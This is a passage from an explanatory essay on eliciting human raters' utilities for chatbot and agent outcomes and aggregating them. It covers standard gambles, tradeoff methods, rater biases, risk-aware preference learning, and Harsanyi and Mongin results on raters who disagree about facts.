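Ann's utility for the hedged answer lies between 0.875 and 0.9375, and Ben's lies between 0.5625 and 0.625. Every chance is a multiple of 1/16, so the developer can draw each gamble as a wheel with 16 equal slots.

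At the midpoints of the two ranges, the equal-weight sum is 0.75 for the hedged answer and 0.5 for each of the other responses. Even at the lowest values in the ranges, the hedged answer scores 0.72. It scored 0.25 under the sum of fitted rewards and 0.45 under the sum of preference strengths.

One question per rater would have been enough here. Both raters chose the hedged answer over the coin flip, so its utility is above 0.5 for each of them and on average. The other three questions matter if the weights are unequal or the developer has more responses to place.

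Health studies usually offer a gamble between perfect health and immediate death, which have no equivalents among a chatbot's answers. *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place on Tissue- and Implant-based Breast Reconstruction?* describes a version that can instead use each patient's most and least preferred outcomes, with seven other outcomes to place between them. A developer with nine responses to one prompt would have the same task, with seven responses to place between a rater's most and least preferred.

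### Other ways to ask

A developer could also keep the gamble fixed and vary the certain option. If the gamble is a coin flip between the full answer and a refusal, the developer would look for a response that Ann considers exactly as good as the coin flip. The manufacturer's leaflet is one, since its utility is 0.5 to both raters. A researcher using money can always raise the certain amount a little, but a developer would have to keep writing new responses until Ann considered one equal to the gamble.

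Raters can also choose between two gambles. Ann could choose between a coin flip that gives either the hedged answer or a refusal, and a gamble that gives the full answer with probability q and a refusal otherwise. The coin flip is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to her, so she should be indifferent when q is 45%. Doubling that q gives her utility for the hedged answer. This method avoids any special appeal a guaranteed response may have, but Ann has to think about two gambles at once.

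All these methods assume that Ann takes the stated probabilities at face value. *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) introduced a tradeoff method that avoids this assumption. In one of the paper's experiments, people imagined having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and chose between two operations. One operation would give them 5 years to live if they had disease 1 and 6 years if they had disease 2. The other would give them 2 years with disease 1 and Y years with disease 2.

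On average, people found the operations equally good when Y was 11.3 years. The researchers then replaced the 6 years with each person's own answer and asked again, and the new average was 17.0. If π is the probability of disease 2, someone who gave these average answers has

π × (u(11.3) − u(6)) = (1 − π) × (u(5) − u(2))

π × (u(17.0) − u(11.3)) = (1 − π) × (u(5) − u(2))

The right-hand sides are the same, so going from 6 to 11.3 years adds as much utility as going from 11.3 to 17.0. The researcher doesn't need to know π, and the result holds even if the person distorts π, provided they distort it the same way both times.

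| Method | What the rater's answers adjust | Responses needed | Relies on stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | The chance in the gamble | A best and a worst | Yes |
| Sure equivalent | The certain response | One at every level | Yes |
| Two gambles | The chance in one gamble | A best and a worst | Yes |
| Tradeoff | One outcome of a gamble | One at every level | No |

The tradeoff method would suit outcomes that can vary in small steps, such as how long a user waits for an answer. It is rarely practical for a handful of fixed texts. Wakker and Deneffe note that the standard gamble needs fine gradations only in the probabilities, which a developer can always supply.

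### Fitting noisy answers

Ann and Ben made no mistakes in the four questions, but real raters do. Bisection cannot correct a mistake, because the developer never returns to the part of the range that an earlier choice ruled out.

Suppose Ben's choices between lotteries A and B follow

P(Ben picks A over B) = σ(s × (U(A) − U(B)))

where U is expected utility and a larger s means fewer errors. If s is 10, Ben accepts a gamble 73% of the time when its chance of a refusal is ten points above his break-even chance. He would then give all four answers in the table only about 20% of the time. There is a 27% chance that he picks the coin flip in the first question, and all the later questions would then be about chances below 50%.

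The developer can avoid this by keeping every answer and finding the utility and the value of s that make the whole set of answers most probable. If the questions are close to Ben's break-even chance and s is known, the standard error of his utility after n answers is about 2/(s√n). If s is 10, the standard error is 0.05 after 16 answers and 0.03 after about 44. If s were 5, the developer would need four times as many answers for the same standard error.

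It helps to start the search in the right range. Abdellaoui and colleagues first had each person find values at which they were sure of one choice and values at which they were sure of the other, then used bisection only between those values. They also repeated one choice in each search to check consistency, and people gave the same answer at least 92% of the time.

Noise distorts the result less here than in a Bradley–Terry reward, where the gap between two responses' rewards depends on how often the rater picks each one. In a standard gamble, a response's utility is the lottery probability at which the rater picks each option half the time. That probability doesn't depend on s, or on the errors being logistic, as long as errors in both directions are equally likely when the options are equally good. A noisier rater has to answer more questions, but the estimate converges to the same utility.

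Forty-four questions per response is far too many for a large dataset. The developer can instead train a network on choices between lotteries, using the Bradley–Terry loss with each lottery's average reward in place of a single response's reward. The network can then use answers about similar responses to estimate a response's utility, although errors in which responses it treats as similar will affect the estimates. To use the result in Harsanyi's sum, the developer needs a separate function for each rater.

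### A common unit across prompts and a test of the axioms

Separate standard gambles for each prompt put its responses on their own scale from 0 to 1. Training requires a common unit across prompts, which further lotteries can supply. Suppose a user is equally likely to ask about the painkiller or ask for help with a cover letter. The developer asks Ann to choose between two changes to the model. One moves 10 percentage points of probability from her least favourite painkiller answer to her favourite. The other moves a different number of points from her least favourite cover letter response to her favourite.

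If Ann is indifferent when the cover letter gets 50 points, the whole range from worst to best cover letter matters a fifth as much to her as the range for the painkiller. The developer then multiplies her cover-letter utilities by 0.2. This works only for comparing one person's utilities with each other, because no choice that Ann or Ben makes between lotteries can show whether her range from worst to best matters as much as his.

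With a fourth response, the developer can also test whether Ann has an expected-utility function. She places the hedged answer at 0.9 and the leaflet at 0.5. The developer then offers her a choice between the leaflet for certain and a gamble that yields either the hedged answer or a refusal. If she maximizes expected utility, she will be indifferent when the chance of the hedged answer is 0.5/0.9, or about 56%. If she reliably requires 70% instead, no set of utilities fits all three of her answers.

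But it takes many questions to establish that a discrepancy is reliable. If each break-even chance has a standard error of 5 points, the 14-point discrepancy is only about 1.8 times its own standard error. A rater who satisfies the axioms would show a discrepancy at least that large in about one test in 13.

Analysts who advise a single client usually point out such inconsistencies and ask the client to resolve them. Wakker and Deneffe designed the tradeoff method partly for this purpose. A developer could do the same with a small panel of raters, and would then measure their considered preferences instead of their first reactions.

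### How the question changes the answer

After the tradeoff questions, Wakker and Deneffe gave some of the same people standard gambles. The tradeoff answers had identified outcomes a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up each person's utility scale, so expected utility theory predicted exactly what the break-even chances should be. A second experiment used money.

| Position on the tradeoff scale | Predicted break-even chance | Average answer, years of life | Average answer, money |
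|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 25% | 53.5% | 35.8% |
| One half | 50% | 69.8% | 56.3% |
| Three quarters | 75% | 87.5% | 79.3% |

The standard gamble gave every intermediate outcome a higher utility than the tradeoff method did, especially when lives were at stake. The experiments were small. Only 20 people answered the standard gambles about lives, and 35 answered those about money. But if standard gambles distort raters' judgments of responses to medical prompts in the same way, a developer will overestimate how much raters like cautious, middling responses.

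One likely cause is the certainty effect, in which people value an option more because it involves no risk. A developer can detect it by also asking the two-gamble question. If Ann's break-even chance is 90% when the hedged answer is certain, q should be 45% when both options are uncertain. If q is 35% instead, her utility for the hedged answer appears to be 0.9 in the first format and 0.7 in the second.

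Distorted probabilities can also raise a break-even chance that is already high, but they can't fully explain the table. People typically overweight probabilities below about a third, which would push the answer in the top row below 25%, but the actual answers were far above that.

The form of the answer also affects the results. People who answer by adjusting a probability may pay more attention to probabilities, and so to the risk. Wakker and Deneffe found that sure equivalents agreed much better with the tradeoff results, and for money the difference between the two was not significant.

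Lipman and colleagues also considered loss aversion. Ann may come to think of the certain response as something she already has, so that the gamble offers a gain of 1 − u and threatens a loss of u. If losses count λ times as much as gains, her break-even chance p satisfies

p × (1 − u) = λ × (1 − p) × u, which gives u = p / (p + λ(1 − p))

The median λ among the 97 students analysed was 2. With that value, Ann's 90% corresponds to a utility of 0.82 and Ben's 60% to 0.43. After this correction, Ben would prefer the coin flip to the hedged answer, so he and Ann would no longer agree. The equal-weight sum still ranks the hedged answer first, at 0.62. If both raters have the same λ, the hedged answer falls below 0.5 only when λ exceeds about 3.7. Three quarters of the students had a λ of 3.5 or less.

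### What health economists have found

Health economists have extensively compared the standard gamble with two other methods. On a rating scale, people mark a point between death and perfect health. In a time trade-off, they say how many years in perfect health would be as good as a longer period of illness. If 8 healthy years are as good as 10 years with an illness, the illness has a value of 0.8.

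*Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble* (Morimoto and Fukui, 2007) reviewed 993 measurements from 164 articles. Rating scales tended to give the lowest values and standard gambles the highest. Healthy volunteers valued moderate angina at 0.718 on a rating scale, 0.832 in time trade-offs and 0.903 in standard gambles. For severe angina the values were 0.354, 0.555 and 0.707, so the gamble gave twice the value of the rating scale. A developer who asks raters for scores out of ten and treats the scores as expected utilities could make errors this large.

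Lipman and colleagues tried to remove the difference between students' answers to gambles and their answers to time trade-offs. They measured each student's loss aversion, probability weighting and attitude to extra years of life, and corrected the answers for all three.

| Health state | Time trade-off | Standard gamble | Time trade-off, corrected | Standard gamble, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
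| Mildest | 0.665 | 0.750 | 0.492 | 0.506 |
| Middle | 0.605 | 0.706 | 0.442 | 0.456 |
| Most severe | 0.390 | 0.518 | 0.279 | 0.319 |

After correction, the differences between the methods were no longer significant. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, had similarly reconciled standard gambles with sure equivalents. They recommend using corrected utilities when an analyst can't discuss the biases with the person face to face.

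A developer would do better to use such corrections to check whether the preferred response changes, as with Ann and Ben above, than to treat the corrected numbers as exact. When Lipman and colleagues assumed standard curves for the biases instead of measuring each person's freely, gaps of about 0.1 remained. The corrections also moved the value of the mildest state further from the official Dutch value of 0.876, and 29 of the 97 students valued some health state below another that was no better in any respect.

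No other method provides a neutral standard. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures in glioma in the UK* says the gamble is generally considered to have the strongest theoretical basis, because it follows from expected-utility theory. But in *What is it going to be, TTO or SG?* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2020), people asked which result better reflected their own view favoured the time trade-off. That method has its own biases, because people who care less about distant years, or who are loss averse, may give values that are too high (Lipman, Attema and Versteegh, 2022, *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*).

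Group discussion may not help either. Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2020) found that the usual difference between gambles and time trade-offs did not change when people made the decisions collectively.

### Raters who won't gamble

Some people refuse to make the trade. In *Impact of caregiver and parenting status on time trade-off and standard gamble*, anyone unwilling to give up time or take a risk received the highest possible value, 0.95. Only 23.3% of caregivers would give up any time to avoid one health state, compared with 46.0% of other people. In an online survey, *What utility scores do mental health service users, healthcare professionals and members of the general public attribute to different health states?*, people gave up no time in 12% of time trade-off answers and the maximum in 26%.

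A rater whose value is at the ceiling may sincerely think that no chance of a refusal is acceptable when a person is in pain, which would violate the continuity axiom if they meant it literally. But raters also have another reason to answer this way, since they are judging imaginary gambles over messages to strangers, and always picking the certain response is the fastest way to finish the task.

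Several checks can separate the two. A careless rater tends to give the same extreme answer on every prompt, even when little is at stake, and to keep giving it when the developer changes the chances. The developer can also include questions that test only the order of the responses. If Ann picks a guaranteed refusal over a gamble between the full and hedged answers, she has probably not read the question. Random clicking flattens the curve of her choices without moving its halfway point, whereas a habit of choosing the guaranteed option moves that point.

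A developer could also give the choices real consequences by selecting one question at random and having a test version of the model follow the rater's decision. Abdellaoui and colleagues had to use hypothetical choices because their sums were too large to pay. They cite reviews that found little difference between hypothetical and real choices in simple tasks. But those reviews are about money, and most people attend more closely to money than to a chatbot's reply to someone else.

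### One user or millions of prompts

Even if Ann answers carefully, it isn't obvious that a developer should copy her dislike of risk. She was thinking about one person with one painkiller, while the developer is choosing how a model will respond to everyone who asks.

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, illustrates the problem with a rescue service that can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would save the one, and Thoma considers this neither irrational nor immoral. But if a designer has to decide 100 independent cases of this kind at once, refusing the risk seems unreasonable, because always taking it saves 150 people on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

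The same thing happens with Ann's preferences. The hedged answer is worth 0.6 on her preference-strength scale. She rejects a gamble with a 70% chance of the full answer because she requires 90%. Over 1,000 independent prompts, the hedged answer gives a total strength of 600, while the gamble gives about 700. The chance that the gamble gives less than 600 is below one in a billion. If the developer trains on Ann's expected utilities, the model will favour the hedged answer every time.

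For Ann and Ben, the hedged answer ranks first if the developer counts their dislike of risk, and last if the developer adds up the strengths of their preferences instead.

Thoma sees drawbacks on both sides. Designers settle many cases at once, which favours ignoring dislike of risk in individual cases. But reasonable people differ in how much risk they accept, and a company that imposes one attitude on everyone takes over decisions that individuals used to make. Users also have to live with the result in their own case. Thoma discusses the option of letting users set the level of risk themselves. But Ann and Ben are raters, and the person in pain may be more or less cautious than either of them.

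The argument from large numbers also depends on the risks being independent. The model's random choice between a full answer and a refusal is independent for each user. But if the full answer contains a wrong dose, every user who receives it gets the same wrong dose, and answering more prompts won't average out the harm.

It also assumes that Ann thinks 700 well-informed users make up for 300 who get nothing. The developer can check this by asking her to imagine that 1,000 people send this prompt, and that the model either gives all of them the hedged answer or gives the full answer to N of them and refuses the rest. How large must N be for her to prefer the second option? If Ann says 600, the 90% she required for one user reflects a dislike of risk that disappears when she considers everyone together. If she still says 900, she objects to the refusals themselves, and the developer can't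 use the number of prompts as a reason to override her.

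## Asking about AI agents whose actions have uncertain results

So far Ann and Ben have judged texts, which are complete when they read them. An AI agent also sends messages, buys things and changes files, and the results can depend on facts that nobody knew when it acted. Suppose the person with the painkiller asks an agent to reorder the tablets. It can order from an online pharmacy and the tablets will arrive today, but there is a 1% chance that the listing is wrong and the tablets are of a dangerous strength. Or it can check with the person's own pharmacist first, which rules out the mistake but delays the delivery by a day.

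Ordering at once is a lottery even if the agent does it every time, because the result depends on the pharmacy. Someone has to estimate the probabilities, whereas in the earlier examples the developer could calculate them because they came from the model's own random choice between texts. The developer also has to decide what counts as an outcome, and whether to show Ann one result or the whole range.

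### Judging the result or the decision

Suppose Ann compares pairs of runs, one in which the agent ordered at once and one in which it checked first, and she never makes a mistake. She picks ordering at once in the 99% of comparisons where it brought the right tablets a day sooner, and checking first in the 1% where ordering at once brought the wrong ones. A developer who fits a Bradley–Terry reward to the two actions gets a gap of log(99/1), or about 4.6, in favour of ordering at once. The gap would be the same whether Ann thinks the wrong tablets are twice as bad as a day's delay or a thousand times as bad, because her choices record only how often each action turned out better.

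The developer could instead assign a reward to each of the three possible results and average them using the 99% and 1% chances. But that requires knowing how much worse the wrong tablets are than the delay, which the developer can't learn from error-free comparisons of sure outcomes.

Ann could also judge the decision by what the agent could have known at the time. She would then give the same verdict on every run in which the agent ordered at once, including the unlucky ones, and each comparison would in effect be a choice between lotteries. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the developer phrases the question.

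Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether the wording of a question changes people's judgments. They used a simulated delivery vehicle that could enter a tunnel and come out of another at random. They asked ten people which path reflected better decision-making, ten others which path they would prefer to start with, and a control group of ten which path they preferred. Neither of the first two wordings produced a statistically significant shift towards the kind of judgment it was meant to encourage. The question about which path to start with instead produced a significant shift towards judging the decision, which the other question was meant to encourage.

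Training had stronger effects. In a version of the task without random events, people who had learned to calculate a particular measure followed it closely in their choices. But when people learned to judge decisions in one task and then switched to another, the training made no significant difference to their judgments. A developer therefore can't assume that raters follow the instructions, and should include some pairs in which a good decision turned out badly because of bad luck.

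### What counts as an outcome

The simplest description of an outcome is the final state, such as which tablets arrived and when, but people may also care about how the agent got there. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,019 runs by agents that operate computers and phones. The annotators read every screenshot and action, and failed a run if the agent gave a correct answer that it hadn't obtained or verified on the device. A lucky guess and a checked answer therefore count as different outcomes, even though the user receives the same information.

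Harsanyi's theorem allows outcomes to be defined either as final states alone or as final states together with how the agent reached them, provided that the raters and the collective rank lotteries over the same outcomes. A developer who collects labels about how the agent worked therefore can't treat those labels as utilities of final states.

Treating a whole run as the outcome also allows judgments that aren't sums over the run's steps. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare pairs of runs by agents that use software tools. In their safety cases, the worst unsafe episode determines the label, so a run with one serious violation is no better than a run with two equally serious ones. Adding up a negative reward for each violation can't reproduce this, but a single reward for the whole run can. Expected utility requires averaging over possible runs, but it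 doesn't require adding up the steps within a run.

Sun and colleagues discard runs spoiled by network failures or by websites that block bots, so that a failure label reflects the agent's own performance. This makes sense for comparing agents, but a developer who wants to estimate the expected utility of releasing an agent needs to count those runs too, because users will also have network failures, sometimes halfway through a payment.

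### Who supplies the probabilities

Raters who judge an action before it is carried out have to predict its results. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, collected 1,130 comparisons of plans for repairing harm that an agent had already caused. In their opening example, attackers have taken over a vendor's official server, and an agent installs a routine-looking update from it that makes the computer part of a network the attackers control. The agent could disconnect the computer, restore a backup, or wipe the disk and start again. Raters score such plans on eight qualities, including likelihood of success and avoidance of new harms, then pick the better plan.

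Two raters judged each of 130 pairs, and their agreement was 0.15, barely above chance. Li and colleagues attribute this to different views of what makes a good recovery. But raters with the same values can also disagree about which plan will work, and their overall choices don't show which kind of disagreement was responsible. In Wang and colleagues' study, human reviewers of finished runs agreed much more, at 0.71 to 0.86, but they had detailed scoring rules and saw only pairs on which AI judges had already given a consistent verdict.

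*DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada et al., 2026) separates the choice of an action from its result. Nineteen researchers chose which actions an agent should take when writing a report, such as adding a section on datasets. After reading the report, they judged how well the agent had carried out the chosen actions. The study collected 8,103 choices and 5,230 judgments. Participants cited the system's limitations as a reason for rejecting an action in only 19 cases, so the choices probably reflect what they wanted much more than whether they thought the agent would succeed.

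| Source | What the rater judges | Does the rater know the result? | Who estimates the chances? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | One finished run | Yes | Nobody |
| Wang and colleagues | Two finished runs | Yes | Nobody |
| Li and colleagues | Two written plans | No | The rater |
| Balepur and colleagues | Proposed actions, then the report | Only at the second stage | The rater, at the first stage |

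A developer can also simulate the results. *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing evaluators a simulation of what happened after a user acted on a chatbot's advice, before they give feedback. The evaluators no longer have to predict the result, but the probability of each result now depends on the simulator's assumptions, and one simulation shows only one of many possible results.

None of these methods gives the rater the full lottery. In the tablet example, the developer could tell Ann that out of 1,000 orders placed immediately, 990 bring the right tablets today and 10 bring the wrong ones. Her choice would then depend more on how she values the results and less on her guesses about pharmacies.

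### Learning costs from uncertain decisions

A developer who knows the chances can infer from Ann's decisions how she trades off one kind of error against another. Laidlaw and Russell (*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, 2021) study a person who repeatedly makes a yes-or-no decision without knowing which answer is right. They call the problem inverse decision theory, because the learner works backwards from the decisions to how bad the person considers each kind of error.

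One example is whether to quarantine a traveller who may have a dangerous disease. If a perfectly accurate test is negative, nobody would choose quarantine, so the decision reveals nothing about the official's values. If the traveller has symptoms but no test result, officials who weigh public health against personal freedom differently may make different decisions.

Let q be the probability that the traveller is infected. Let c be the cost of quarantining a healthy person and 1 − c the cost of releasing an infected one. Setting the two costs to add up to 1 loses nothing, because only their ratio affects the decision. Quarantine has an expected cost of (1 − q)c, and release has an expected cost of q(1 − c). The official should therefore choose quarantine when

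q(1 − c) ≥ (1 − q)c, which simplifies to q ≥ c

An official who quarantines travellers once their chance of infection reaches 20% treats releasing an infected traveller as four times as bad as detaining a healthy one.

A standard gamble finds this kind of threshold by varying the chance from one question to the next. Laidlaw and Russell prove that a learner can also find it from decisions people make anyway, provided that enough cases fall near the threshold. If the official always follows the rule, the learner can estimate c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from m decisions, where

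m ≥ log(2/δ) / (d × ε)

Here d is the density of cases near the threshold. If the cases are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, d is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the learner needs 738. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. If every case is clear, with none near the threshold, d is zero and the learner cannot estimate c this precisely, however many decisions it observes.

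An agent that asks Ann's permission before each purchase would produce this kind of record. If a day's delay is a loss of 1 to her and the wrong tablets are a loss of L, she should insist on checking when the chance of a mistake is above 1/L. A few dozen decisions about doubtful pharmacies could therefore provide a lot of information about L, while thousands of approvals for purchases that carry no risk would provide none.

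The result assumes that Ann maximizes expected utility and that she and the developer both know the chances. It also assumes that she makes no random errors, which is why the number of decisions grows only in proportion to 1/ε. With random errors, halving ε would take about four times as many decisions, as it does with the standard gamble.

Laidlaw and Russell allow for some systematic errors. For example, an emergency doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate, but use those two measurements as well as possible. A learner who knows which information the doctor used can still recover the costs at the same rate, but one who has to infer it needs more decisions. The same difficulty arises when a rater reads an agent's closing message and skips the screenshots.

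Ann could also write down how much risk the agent should take. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares written instructions with choices in an experiment on choice under risk. One AI agent received a person's 13 earlier choices, and another received the person's written instructions. The choices conveyed preferences better for about half the participants and the instructions for a quarter, with no difference for the rest. Choices are therefore a reasonable default, but a written explanation would work better for some raters.

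### Rare failures and the wrong model of risk

The threshold gives the wrong costs if Ann doesn't weigh chances as expected utility requires. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, studied this problem with a simulated robot moving among pedestrians. In each scene the robot could take one of seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. The researchers used 50 simulated runs of each action as its lottery and recorded five features of every run, including progress towards the goal, distance from pedestrians and the number of collisions.

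Simulated users then compared the actions. Some users maximized expected utility, and others followed cumulative prospect theory, which combines loss aversion with distorted probabilities. The researchers trained two learners on the comparisons, both using a Bradley–Terry model of choices between lotteries. One learner assumed expected utility, while the other jointly estimated the weights on the features and the user's attitude to risk.

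When the users maximized expected utility, the learner that assumed expected utility chose the better actions in new scenes. When the users followed prospect theory, the other learner did better and kept improving with more data, while the expected-utility learner's choices remained worse. Tung and colleagues suggest that the expected-utility learner wrongly treated the users' attitude to risk as a difference in how much they valued the outcomes.

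The study used only simulated users, who followed the same equations as the learners, so it shows that assuming the wrong model can lead to worse actions, but not which model describes real people. It also measured the learners' actions instead of how accurately they recovered the weights, and a developer who wants to apply Harsanyi's theorem needs accurate utilities. Fifty runs may also be too few to reveal rare failures, since a failure with a 1% chance per run has a 61% chance of not appearing in any of them.

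The tablets show how large the error can be. Suppose Ann finds ordering at once exactly as good as checking first when the chance of the wrong tablets is 1%. The right tablets today cost 0, a day's delay costs 1, and the wrong tablets cost L. A developer who assumes expected utility concludes that

0.01 × L = 1, so L = 100

But Ann may give small chances extra weight. The formula that Tung and colleagues use for this is

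w(p) = e^(−(−ln p)^g)

where a g below 1 exaggerates small chances. With g at 0.69, a value from the milder of their two prospect-theory profiles, w(0.01) is 0.057. A 1% chance then affects Ann's decision as much as a 5.7% chance should, and

0.057 × L = 1, so L = 17.6

Ann gave the same answer in both cases, but the first developer thinks the wrong tablets are more than five times as bad as the second does. Loss aversion makes no difference here, because the delay and the wrong tablets are both losses compared with getting the right tablets today.

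The learned value of L can change what the agent does. Suppose another pharmacy gets 3% of orders wrong. Over 1,000 orders, ordering at once causes about 30 wrong deliveries, while checking first causes 1,000 delays. If L is 100, the wrong deliveries are as bad as 3,000 delays, so the agent should check first. If L is 17.6, they are as bad as 528 delays, so it should order at once.

The error also affects how much Ann's preferences count in Harsanyi's sum. If the developer gives the wrong tablets a utility of 0 and the right tablets today a utility of 1, avoiding a delay is worth 0.01 to Ann by the first calculation and 0.057 by the second. With the same weight on her utility, avoiding the delay would count more than five times as much in the sum under the second calculation.

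Ann may really think that one dangerous delivery is as bad as 100 delays, so the developer shouldn't assume that the smaller L is right. The developer could ask her how many wrong deliveries would be as bad as delaying all 1,000 orders. Her answer should be 10 if L is 100 and about 57 if L is 17.6.

### Judging part of a run

Some of the runs that Sun and colleagues collected last 100 steps, so a developer might show raters short clips instead. The usual method then gives each step a reward and assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total. Knox and colleagues point out that this method can favour a clip of a car speeding towards a wall that ends just before the crash over a clip of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape.

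They also tested the assumption in their delivery-vehicle experiment, using 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. A model based on total reward predicted the choices with an average loss of 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing (lower is better). A model based on regret, which measures how far the moves fell short of the best possible play, had a loss of 0.57. Because the task involved no chance, this is evidence about how people judge incomplete runs, not about their attitude to risk.

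The regret model assumes that raters know which moves are best. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example of what can happen when they don't. Suppose a person wants a robot on a grid to reach treasure quickly, and wrongly believes that if the robot leaves the grid on the left, it will reappear on the right, close to the treasure. The person will prefer a clip in which the robot goes left. A learner that is given the real layout and assumes the person knows it will infer that the person values being on the left.

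Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by

(total reward during the clip) + V(final state)

where V is the person's own estimate of the reward still to come. The learner fits the rewards and V together, so the mistaken belief about the grid affects V and leaves the rewards intact. In a simulation, they gave two artificial raters the same goal but different beliefs about whether the robot could pass through walls. The learner recovered the same rewards from both, though it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

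They argue that this method doesn't require comparisons between lotteries. Over a long run, an agent spends different shares of its time in different states, and these shares can serve as probabilities. But this works only if a person's utility for a run is the sum of the rewards for its steps, which isn't true of someone who judges a run by its worst episode.

Their proof also assumes that the rater expects the effects of any clip on later events to fade, which is a poor assumption for an agent that can delete the only copy of a file or send someone dangerous tablets. When two clips end in the same state, V is the same for both and cancels out, and in the simulations such pairs also made learning faster. But if Ann compares a clip that ends with the order placed and one that ends with a call to the pharmacist, her choice still depends on what she expects to happen next.

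## Handling raters who disagree about the facts

Raters who expect different results may approve of the same action for opposite reasons. Harsanyi's theorem assumes shared probabilities, so it doesn't cover this case, and a weighted sum of the raters' utilities can rank an action they all want below an alternative.

Suppose the developer is considering putting a bold overdose warning above every answer about painkillers. Nobody knows yet whether the warning will lead most users to manage the dose themselves, because it reassures them that the answer covers everything, or send most of them to a pharmacist. Ann wants users to manage on their own, and Ben wants them to ask a pharmacist. Leaving the warning out is worth 0 to both Ann and Ben.

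| | Most users manage alone | Most users ask a pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, Ann's utility | 1 | −1.2 |
| Warning, Ben's utility | −1.2 | 1 |
| Sum of the two utilities | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Ann's probability | 90% | 10% |
| Ben's probability | 10% | 90% |

Ann expects a utility of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.78 from the warning. Ben's probabilities and utilities are hers swapped between the two ways users might react, so he also expects 0.78, and both approve. But their utilities add up to −0.2 however users react, so a collective that maximizes the expected sum will reject the warning whatever it believes about users.

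Ann and Ben couldn't both approve of the warning if they shared a probability q that most users will manage alone. Ann would then expect 2.2q − 1.2 from it and Ben 1 − 2.2q. These always add to −0.2, so at least one would oppose the warning. They can both approve only because Ann's q is above 55% and Ben's is below 45%.

Unequal weights help only if the collective also leans towards one rater's view of the facts. With 60% of the weight on Ann, the warning scores 0.12 if most users manage alone and −0.32 if they don't. The collective then approves the warning if it is more than 73% sure that Ann is right about users.

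### Why one belief and one utility function don't fit

Leaning towards Ann fixes the problem for this warning, but not for every action the developer might consider. The proof of Harsanyi's theorem shows why.

Pareto indifference still makes the collective's score for an action a weighted sum of the raters' expected utilities, plus a constant, but each expected utility now uses that rater's own probabilities:

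W(action) = a × (Ann's expected utility) + b × (Ben's expected utility) + constant

Next, separate the score into the parts that come from each state of the world. Apart from constants, an outcome x contributes

- 0.9a × u_Ann(x) + 0.1b × u_Ben(x) if most users manage alone
- 0.1a × u_Ann(x) + 0.9b × u_Ben(x) if most users ask a pharmacist

If a and b are equal, Ann's values count nine times as much as Ben's in the first state and a ninth as much in the second. But a collective that maximizes expected utility has a single utility function, which ranks outcomes the same way in both states. Its probabilities can give one state more weight than the other, but they can't change how Ann's values trade off against Ben's within a state, so either a or b has to be zero.

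Mongin (1995) proved general results of this kind in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*. He used the theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a person's preferences among uncertain actions determine both a utility function and a set of probabilities. Mongin's later paper *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* derives these results more simply by allowing lotteries as outcomes.

The results depend on how diverse the group is. People's beliefs are independent if nobody's probabilities are a weighted sum of other people's. Their utilities are independent if nobody's utility function is a weighted sum of other people's plus a constant. If everyone, including the collective, maximizes expected utility, the collective must look like this:

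| Pareto condition | If beliefs are independent | If utilities are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | It has one person's utilities, or their exact reverse | It has one person's beliefs |
| Semistrong or Weak Pareto | It has one person's utilities | It has one person's beliefs |
| Strong Pareto | No solution, unless everyone's utilities are equivalent or exactly opposed | No solution, unless everyone's beliefs are identical |

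When beliefs and utilities are both independent, the conditions in the first two rows of the table make the collective take both from a single person, though Pareto indifference also allows that person's utilities to be reversed. Under Strong Pareto there is no solution. Even a dictatorship fails, because when the dictator is indifferent between two actions and someone else isn't, Strong Pareto requires the collective to follow the other person. In Savage's framework, the results for Weak and Strong Pareto also assume that everyone agrees about at least one pair of outcomes.

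Ann and Ben have different beliefs, and neither person's utility function is a rescaled or reversed version of the other's. With only two people, these conditions are enough for Weak Pareto to require the developer to adopt either all of Ann's values and beliefs or all of Ben's.

Some groups avoid this problem. If everyone has the same beliefs, Harsanyi's theorem applies. If everyone has the same values, the collective can adopt those values and average the beliefs. A third, less attractive exception occurs when interests are exactly opposed, as Ann's and Ben's would be if their losses were −1 instead of −1.2. A collective with weights of 1 on Ann and 0.1 on Ben would then satisfy Strong Pareto. It would have Ann's utility function, but the positive weight on Ben would make it 99% sure of Ann's view that most users manage alone, which is more confident than Ann herself is.

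Larger groups can avoid the problem in a more useful way. Suppose the group also includes Dan, who has Ann's values and Ben's beliefs, and Eve, who has Ben's values and Ann's beliefs. Dan and Eve each expect 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1.2 = −0.98 from the warning, so the four raters are not unanimous. Their expected utilities add up to −0.4. A collective that believes the two reactions are equally likely and adds up all four utility functions also gets −0.4, and it would match the raters' total for any other action too. So a summed utility and an averaged belief can satisfy even Strong Pareto if people's values are unrelated to their beliefs.

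### Spurious unanimity

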